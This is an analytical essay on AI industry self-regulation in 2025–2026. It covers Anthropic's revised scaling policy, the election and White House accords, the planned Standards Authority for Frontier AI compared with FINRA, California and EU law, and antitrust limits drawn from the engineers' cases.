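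In February 2026, before it reached those levels, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and turned the stricter security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, but it kept the safeguards it already had. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment had never been absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But many people had thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them.

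Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it somewhat. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. Outsiders review the risk reports only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

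The argument for honesty is a good one, but accepting it means conceding a lot to the critics of voluntary codes. The pause would have been the part of the policy hardest on Anthropic, and the company removed it before anyone could see whether it would honour it. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for companies with reckless competitors. Frequent revision also makes it harder to hold a company to any particular text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in under five months. Anthropic does at least include a log of its changes, which not every company does.

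A company can still pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did just before the White House accord.

### The accord on elections

In February 2024, technology companies at a security conference in Munich agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Twenty-seven companies eventually signed, including AI developers and social media platforms. Their eight commitments included detecting and labelling deceptive election content, working with outside experts and telling the public what they were doing.

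In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, looked at three occasions when the companies could report their progress. About 85 per cent gave some information to Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee and had written to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent a report for the accord's own website, and 12 of the 27 answered the institute's questions in December 2024. The institute found that companies addressed 66 per cent of the eight commitments on average.

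Warner may have received so many more replies because a senator can call a hearing or sponsor a bill. He also asked before the American election, while the Brennan Center asked after it, when companies may have lost interest. Either way, most signatories didn't respond through the accord's own reporting process.

Since transparency was one of the eight pledges, a company's failure to answer counts against it more here than in the White House study. The answers that companies did give are weak evidence of what they did, because the institute accepted their claims as truthful and did not try to verify them. Some replies were detailed, such as Google's, which described its €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. Others had almost no content. X, for example, wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measure. The tests of Content Credentials,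 by contrast, checked what platforms did with AI-made uploads.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. The companies can't claim much credit for this, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without the accord, and the signatories had not agreed on a common measure of success.

### How much companies disclose now

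All these assessments depend on what companies choose to publish, and many publish little. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they described their training data. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Much of the fall may be because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report on their own transparency also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, which is a better sign of a decline.

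IBM scored 95 for transparency, far above xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14. Yet IBM had scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments and hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. A company can therefore be very open about its models without being especially good at keeping its joint promises. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses were much more transparent than the rest. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy, in which case sales contracts improve transparency more than pledges do.

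The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and focuses more on catastrophic risks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026.

| | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
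| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Their grades may therefore be harsher than another panel's would be. Mistral complained that the index penalises developers who release their weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Four companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. The ranking is still informative, because the three companies with the best overall grades are also the three that had published safety frameworks before Seoul, which fits the suspicion that careful companies make promises early.

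According to the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies share information privately. Private reports can be useful, as they were in the nuclear industry, but they would make it even harder for researchers to distinguish a company that complies without publicizing it from one that does nothing.

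### Which promises companies kept

The White House commitment on public reporting allows the fairest comparison between kinds of promise, because companies had agreed to publish and silence therefore counts as a failure. All 16 described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses that they prohibited. Only five published safety tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons. Outsiders could check each of these equally well, but they differ greatly in what they cost the company. A description of a model's abilities is advertising, and a list of banned uses offers some legal protection, whereas a safety test takes money and may produce an embarrassing result. (The commitment let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and some signatories built no frontier models, so five is a less dismal number than it seems.)

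Information sharing shows the same pattern. All 16 companies belonged to a government-run consortium on AI safety, which was enough to earn the point for joining a forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving its AI safety institute access to their models.

Specific wording didn't make companies keep a demanding promise. The White House text listed the dangers that red-teaming should cover, including a model's ability to copy itself, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered them all. Specific wording does make failure visible. Anyone can see that Mistral has no safety framework, but it would be very hard to prove that a company had failed to "advance privacy". Vagueness also makes promises easy to keep. The companies had agreed to reward people who reported flaws, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman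 told Transformer that a scheme which excluded many problems with the models themselves would arguably comply. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes all excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

Companies most reliably kept promises that required little sacrifice, especially when outsiders could see by a fixed date whether they had kept them. The Seoul frameworks are the best example. By contrast, a company can rewrite a promise to hold back a profitable model before having to act on it. If this pattern holds, the signatories of the September 2026 accord are more likely to set up its committees than to obey an auditor who objects to a finished model.

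## Whether self-regulation delays or replaces law

If the September accord's signatories set up its committees and change little else, the accord's main effect may be on Congress. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can see what lawmakers would have done without the accord. To study it, researchers have worked out when companies would find it worthwhile to forestall a law, and tested whether voluntary measures change people's minds about needing one.

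### The price of forestalling a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that people who want a law must spend time and money organising to get it. In the paper's model, companies first decide how much to improve voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to organise. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. Every voluntary improvement leaves less for a law to achieve, so companies can prevent a law by improving just enough that organising is no longer worth the time and money.

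Suppose people living near some factories value each percentage point cut in pollution at 2. A law would cut pollution by 40 per cent, and organising to get it would cost them 30. If the factories do nothing, the residents organise, because the law is worth 80 to them, or 50 after the cost of organising. But if the factories voluntarily cut pollution by 26 per cent, the law would add only 14 points, worth 28, so the residents don't organise. The voluntary cut is worth 52 to them, 2 more than they would have gained from the law. The factories avoid the other 14 points of cuts and the expense of lobbying. Both sides are better off because neither has paid for a political fight.

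The harder it is for people to organise, the less companies need to do to prevent a law. If organising cost the residents nothing, the factories would have to make the full 40 per cent cut to prevent the law. If it cost 70, a cut of just over 5 per cent would be enough. If it cost more than 80, the residents would never organise, and the factories would not need to make any cut.

Everyone gains only if the voluntary cut doesn't weaken the law that the public could still get. Suppose lawmakers are so impressed by the factories' efforts that they would now settle for a 30 per cent cut. A voluntary cut of 16 per cent is then enough to keep the residents from campaigning for a law. Pollution falls, but the residents end up with a benefit of 32 instead of the 50 they would have had under the original law if the factories had done nothing. They also lose if the factories let pollution creep back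 up and nobody notices.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the model on toxic releases in American states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily people could organise. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as the model predicts. But those states may also have had stricter inspectors or greener customers. The test shows at most that companies respond to a threat of regulation, not that their response prevented any laws.

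### What people ask for once companies have acted

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the groups that would have to demand or write environmental rules. Participants read about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and gave their views on government regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

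The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined the programme. This makes sense, because a law is still needed for companies that stay out. This pattern also gives an industry a reason to write a code that even its most reluctant member will sign, and such a code is likely to be undemanding.

In real politics, opponents would point out a programme's weaknesses and might undo much of the effect. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found something similar in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*. People were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure, automatically enrolling households in green energy plans. The difference disappeared when the researchers told them how little the mild measure would achieve. That measure was a government policy, so the result may not apply to companies' codes, but it suggests that publishing honest figures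 on what a code achieves protects support for a law.

In the video game industry, a voluntary code replaced a proposed law. In 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl backed a bill to create a federal ratings commission. The industry set up its own ratings board that year, and the bill lapsed. Shops largely ignored the ratings at first. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for adults in 2000, 85 per cent succeeded, but by 2010 only 13 per cent did. The voluntary system eventually worked quite well, but it took more than a decade, during which a federal agency was publishing the shops' failures.

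### From a draft order to an accord

In the summer of 2026, the federal government was already asking AI companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials were also circulating a draft executive order that went further by calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the organisation as a public-private body that would supervise model releases. By 28 August, the order had stalled.

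Accounts of the reason differ. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in the Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since the two men's opposition may have changed officials' minds. Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the government was by then considering only industry-run bodies.

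The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, 李 reports. The three companies had already begun talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

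OpenAI confirmed the talks about creating a standards body on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, had just accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). That week, Huang publicly criticised warnings that AI could destroy humanity, calling them "not grounded on science", but he did not publicly criticise the standards body itself.

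On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were forming the group without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

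The planners hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Candidates under discussion for senior posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, although nobody had yet approached some of the candidates.

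Meanwhile, Zuckerberg was working on a lighter alternative to the White House's regulator. At a state dinner for China's president in late September, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, and their conversation led to the White House accord. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped to shape it and win support from other executives, according to reports by Semafor and Politico summarised in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). So the two executives who had opposed the regulator were central to the accord.

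On 29 September, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the three companies behind the planned authority signed the one-page accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

The accord gives companies no deadline for setting up its internal controls, outside audits and board committees, and no penalty if they don't. Johnson called it "a statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump expected the companies to behave because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and because they would be "policing each other", though the published terms give no signatory a right to inspect another.

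The accord and the planned authority could complement each other, since the accord calls for an outside auditor without establishing who is qualified, and the authority would accredit auditors. But the accord could make the authority look unnecessary, especially to Meta, which already has an agreement it likes. In that case, a weak voluntary scheme would have displaced a stronger voluntary one, without necessarily affecting any law.

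### The planned authority beside FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned authority on FINRA. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors trading for manipulation and licenses the people who sell securities, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The authority would copy some of these functions but, on current plans, very little of the legal structure behind them.

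| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A federal statute and registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided; first assessments not expected to cover Meta or many open-model developers |
| Funding | Members' fees | Probably mostly industry, as Hassabis proposed |
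| Finding breaches | Inspects firms and monitors trading | Incident-reporting rules and accredited auditors; its own role in testing is undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Government supervision | The SEC reviews its rules and hears appeals | None |

Supervision by the SEC is the most important difference. Outsiders can object to a FINRA rule before the SEC, which can reject most rules or change them later. A broker that thinks FINRA has punished it unfairly can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a testing standard that their own models passed easily, no public body would have comparable power to reject it.

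Federal law also makes FINRA's penalties effective. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, because the law requires it to be a member. An AI company that the Standards Authority expelled could keep releasing models. It might lose customers or insurance, but only if customers and insurers relied on the authority's judgement.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that the brokerage Alpine Securities was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, couldn't expel it before the SEC reviewed the decision. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to keep a company out of the market, courts might require similar supervision. A purely voluntary body avoids that problem because it can't exclude companies from the market.

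FINRA's history suggests that a voluntary body can acquire legal backing, though slowly. American investment bankers wrote a code of fair practice under a New Deal law, and the code lost its legal force when the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935. Some of the bankers formed a voluntary organisation to continue the work. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let the industry form associations under SEC supervision, and FINRA's predecessor registered the following year. Brokers could choose direct SEC supervision instead until 1983, when Congress made membership of an association compulsory.

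Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not announced the launch of their authority by early December 2026, though they could still meet their timetable. The authority can't show whether it would enforce its rules against one of its founding companies until it has published a standard and someone has failed to meet it.

### Whether the accord displaced a law

The accord can't have caused the draft executive order to stall, because that happened in August, about a month before Zuckerberg and Johnson talked at dinner. But it may have made it easier for the White House to leave the order stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight and dropped it from their plan after the order stalled, so in their case the failure to regulate led to self-regulation.

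The White House's reported instruction to the three companies to agree on standards first is better evidence of delay. If the report is right, officials were treating a code that didn't yet exist as a reason to wait. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and the administration had other reasons to hold back. On the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

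Speaker Johnson helped to inspire the accord, and when he announced it he described the legislative proposals of an earlier House task force as "rendered obsolete". He said that the technology had moved on and that consensus was "elusive", as Duball reports. He did not say that the accord made a law unnecessary. Still, as speaker he has a lot of influence over which bills reach a vote, and he can now point to the accord when people ask what Washington has done about AI.

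Members of Congress kept writing bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals otherwise differ a good deal. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

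The bills show that the accord hasn't ended the effort to legislate, but they are weak evidence that it had no effect. Introducing a bill takes much less support than passing one. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, who were unlikely to change their minds because of an agreement that Trump had praised. Any effect would be on members who were undecided about regulation, and a list of bills wouldn't show their reluctance. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and nobody knows whether it would have had more without the accord.

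Anthropic, one of the signatories, has since circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was too imprecise and would change. So signing the accord didn't commit a company to opposing all legislation, but a company can also support a mild law to prevent a stricter one.

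On the evidence so far, opposition to regulation had already left a gap in the law when the accord was adopted. The accord may help to keep that gap open, but there is little direct evidence that it has. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model suggests the same reading. Companies faced a president who opposed AI legislation and a divided Congress, so they had little federal law to forestall and needed to offer very little. The accord contains few commitments that outsiders could enforce.

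The accord does have broad membership, which the experiments suggest is good at reducing demand for a law. Zuckerberg wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to", but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which may have weakened it as a political argument as well as a safety measure. Researchers could test directly whether the accord reduces demand for a law by describing it accurately to a random half of a group of state legislators, then asking all of them whether they would support a bill on outside audits. Lower support among those who had read about the accord would be much better evidence of delay than anything available now.

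### When voluntary practice becomes a duty

Voluntary practice can also make a law easier to write. Radiologists set up voluntary accreditation for mammography five years before accreditation became compulsory, and states copied a boiler code written by engineers into law. California has done something similar for frontier AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

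The California legislature drew on the frameworks that companies had published before and after the Seoul summit. It found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Without these voluntary frameworks, legislators would have had to invent the requirement and might have faced the objection that nobody could comply. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed, partly because the company thought competition might otherwise push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

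The law resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that in their version the state also has to approve each company's rules. California doesn't approve them, so a company can still write a framework that demands very little. It can also weaken a demanding one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The duty to follow a published promise is an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, but it may make companies more careful about promising anything difficult.

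Voluntary practice may also have limited what California required. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. The law he signed a year later mainly required companies to publish documents that the leading ones were already publishing. The companies' existing frameworks were not his reason for the veto, but once a practice is common, it is an obvious compromise for legislators who can't agree on anything stronger.

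Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers' expertise should inform standards but that developers shouldn't set them alone. ARI wants government to have the final say and to make the standards compulsory, and cites companies' retreats from their own commitments as a reason.

The European Union has come closer to this arrangement. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to fulfil them. Independent experts led the drafting and consulted about a thousand participants, including the companies. For developers of the most capable models, the code's safety section includes a framework much like those promised in Seoul and further duties such as reporting serious incidents.

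Companies can sign the European code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the law behind it, which is binding. Those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law still binds both. By contrast, a company that stays out of the White House accord has no obligations under it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

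The EU's rules for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, depend even more on practitioners. The Act states the requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through committees that include industry experts. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

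The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committees needed much longer. The EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest, largely because the standards weren't ready. This is clearer evidence of delay than anything in the American record, although the delay could have happened without any company acting in bad faith. The committees had a difficult job, and legislators had tied the law's timetable to it. The Act already allowed the Commission to write substitute specifications if standards came late, but the EU chose to extend the deadline instead.

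## Whether industry bodies shut out competitors

The committees that write Europe's AI standards include experts from companies that will have to follow them. These experts know which requirements make a product safer, but they may also know which ones a competitor would struggle to meet. The rules they write can therefore make the public safer while also protecting their employers from competition.

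An industry body can shut out smaller competitors by imposing fixed costs. Suppose it requires a yearly audit that costs every developer $2 million. The audit takes 0.04 per cent of revenue from a developer that brings in $5 billion a year, but 25 per cent from one that brings in $8 million. If the smaller developer was making a profit of 15 per cent, or $1.2 million, it now loses $800,000 a year and may well close.

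The large developer could even profit from the rule. If five such competitors close and it picks up half their customers, it gains $20 million in revenue. At a 15 per cent margin, that is $3 million in profit, more than its audit cost. A large company's support for a strict rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is needed, though the audit may still be a good idea because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

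Definitions can also protect the companies that write them. For example, a body might require responsible developers to be able to withdraw a model after releasing it. This is a reasonable requirement, but developers that publish their models' weights can't meet it, because other people keep copies. Companies that run their models only on servers they control already meet it. The definition would exclude every open-weight developer without anyone testing their models.

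Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, including through a professional society or standards body. Two US Supreme Court cases about engineers show those limits.

### An ethics rule against bidding

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted an ethics rule against competitive bidding. Members couldn't give a prospective client any price information that would let the client compare engineers. The client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation, and only then discuss the fee. If the client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

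The government sued in 1972, and the society defended its rule as a safety measure. It argued that careful design takes time and money, so engineers who competed on price would be tempted to do inferior work that would endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. Courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason". Under this rule, a court asks only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition, however good the other reasons for it may be. A client may sensibly pay more for careful work, and an engineer may sensibly refuse to quote a price before understanding the project. The law allows both decisions, but the engineers broke it by agreeing to impose one choice on every client.

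The Court refused to make an exception for dangerous goods, even though price competition might have made some bridges less safe. It pointed out that cars, drugs, food and many other products can also cause serious harm, so such an exception would amount to repealing the law. An industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

The Court left room for narrower professional rules, such as one against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever defend a rule that restricts competition by pointing to its other benefits. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) reports that the society deleted its ban, and that the Court repeated in 2021 that exceptions to antitrust law are a matter for Congress.

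The society also argued that it never enforced the ban, but the trial court found that it had policed the rule by contacting members and prospective clients. A code without formal penalties can therefore break the law if members agree to restrict competition.

### A boiler code used against a rival

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned a reasonable standard that a competitor's employee helped to misinterpret. A boiler can explode if its water falls too low, so ASME's boiler code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge.

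McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a version that used a floating bulb. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the probe had a short time delay to keep it from cutting off the fuel whenever the level dipped briefly.

In early 1971 a gas company in Brooklyn switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin to answer.

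Hardin replied that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery. The reasoning was wrong because a probe with a delay is safe if the owner installs it high enough for the delay to end before the water falls to that level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

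Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME conceded that the code didn't prohibit time delays. But it added a warning about them at James's suggestion, and customers remained wary. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly, but it never discovered James's part in the original letter. That came out when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually sold everything, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

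The Court ruled six to three that a standards body is liable when people who appear to speak for it use its name to suppress competition, even if it didn't approve the scheme or gain from it. Customers had relied on ASME's reputation, and only ASME could set up procedures to prevent abuse. If ignorance were a defence, standards bodies would have a reason to supervise their volunteers as little as possible.

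The three dissenters worried that antitrust damages, which courts triple, could ruin a non-profit. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and the dissenters thought it might stop answering them to protect itself. ASME later settled with Hydrolevel for $4.75 million. However, the majority noted that the case didn't involve a good-faith interpretation that safety reasonably supported, so the decision threatens honest committees less than the dissenters feared.

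ASME had no power to punish Hydrolevel, but its letter did so much damage because 46 states had adopted its code and customers trusted its judgement. An AI standards body would have similar power to harm a company if hospitals and insurers relied on its opinion, even if it never fined or expelled anyone.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for the sake of safety. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

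Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they object to the "shortcut" of slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. The engineers' case depended on the same difference between acting alone and acting together.

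*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers' complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and welcoming a proposal isn't the same as committing to it. The complaint also cites the July letter in which senior staff at several labs asked for government help to slow automated AI development, but competitors are generally free to lobby the government together. The subscribers would also have difficulty proving a loss if the companies kept releasing models as quickly as before.

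Even a weak lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation, as Felstead feared, because a cautious company lawyer may advise against a meeting that would probably be legal.

### Whether AI companies need an exemption

Much depends on what the companies agree to do. If four of them develop a shared test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and each decides for itself what to do with the result, they are still competing and their customers know more. An agreement not to release any new model for six months looks much more like the engineers' ban on bidding, because no customer can choose a company that disagrees. If a court followed the engineers' case, it might refuse even to consider evidence that the delay would save lives.

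The first kind of cooperation probably doesn't need an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a particular plan.

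One of the experts, citing the engineers' case, doubted that officials are allowed to trade off competition against safety at all. Another warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the panel and didn't publish how many experts gave each answer, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than for judging how many experts hold each view.

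Companies have little general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission last issued guidelines on it in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption to military legislation. But the Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption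 that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations.

Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown could help the leader keep its place, although the leader would also give up the chance to get further ahead. The slowdown could suit Anthropic even if Amodei is entirely sincere. An exemption should therefore depend on how the agreement would affect competitors and safety, which outsiders can judge more easily than motives.

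### Open models and health start-ups

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear it will become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say over the standards. Its first assessments aren't expected to cover many of these developers, which spares them the expense. But the authority could assess them later if their models became capable enough, and by then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might already have written the tests. Giving open-model developers votes before the authority sets its thresholds would address much of this concern.

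The Coalition for Health AI has faced a similar complaint. After Republicans in Congress objected to its planned testing laboratories, officials in the Trump administration's health department also criticised it as favouring large companies. Its members include start-ups and patient groups, which partly answers the complaint, but a start-up can belong to a consortium without much influence over what the consortium publishes.

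The coalition's certification doesn't cover products, so it can't directly keep a start-up's product off the market. Its guidance could still indirectly favor large vendors, which can spread the cost of the local testing that hospitals ask for over many more sales. Giving up the laboratories removed a possible barrier to start-ups, but also some protection for patients at small hospitals.

### Stronger penalties, greater legal risk

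An industry body that only gives advice is unlikely to do a competitor much harm, but its members can ignore it. If the body can expel members, they have more reason to comply, but a company it expels also has more reason to sue. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that a cooperative of office-supply shops had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member, but that the expulsion could be illegal if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. An AI body would need that kind of power for the threat of expulsion to influence a large developer.

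Legal authority doesn't protect an industry body from antitrust law unless the government also supervises how the body uses it. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but practising dentists controlled it. The board sent letters telling non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law, because the state didn't actively supervise it. FINRA is in a safer position because it has a government supervisor.

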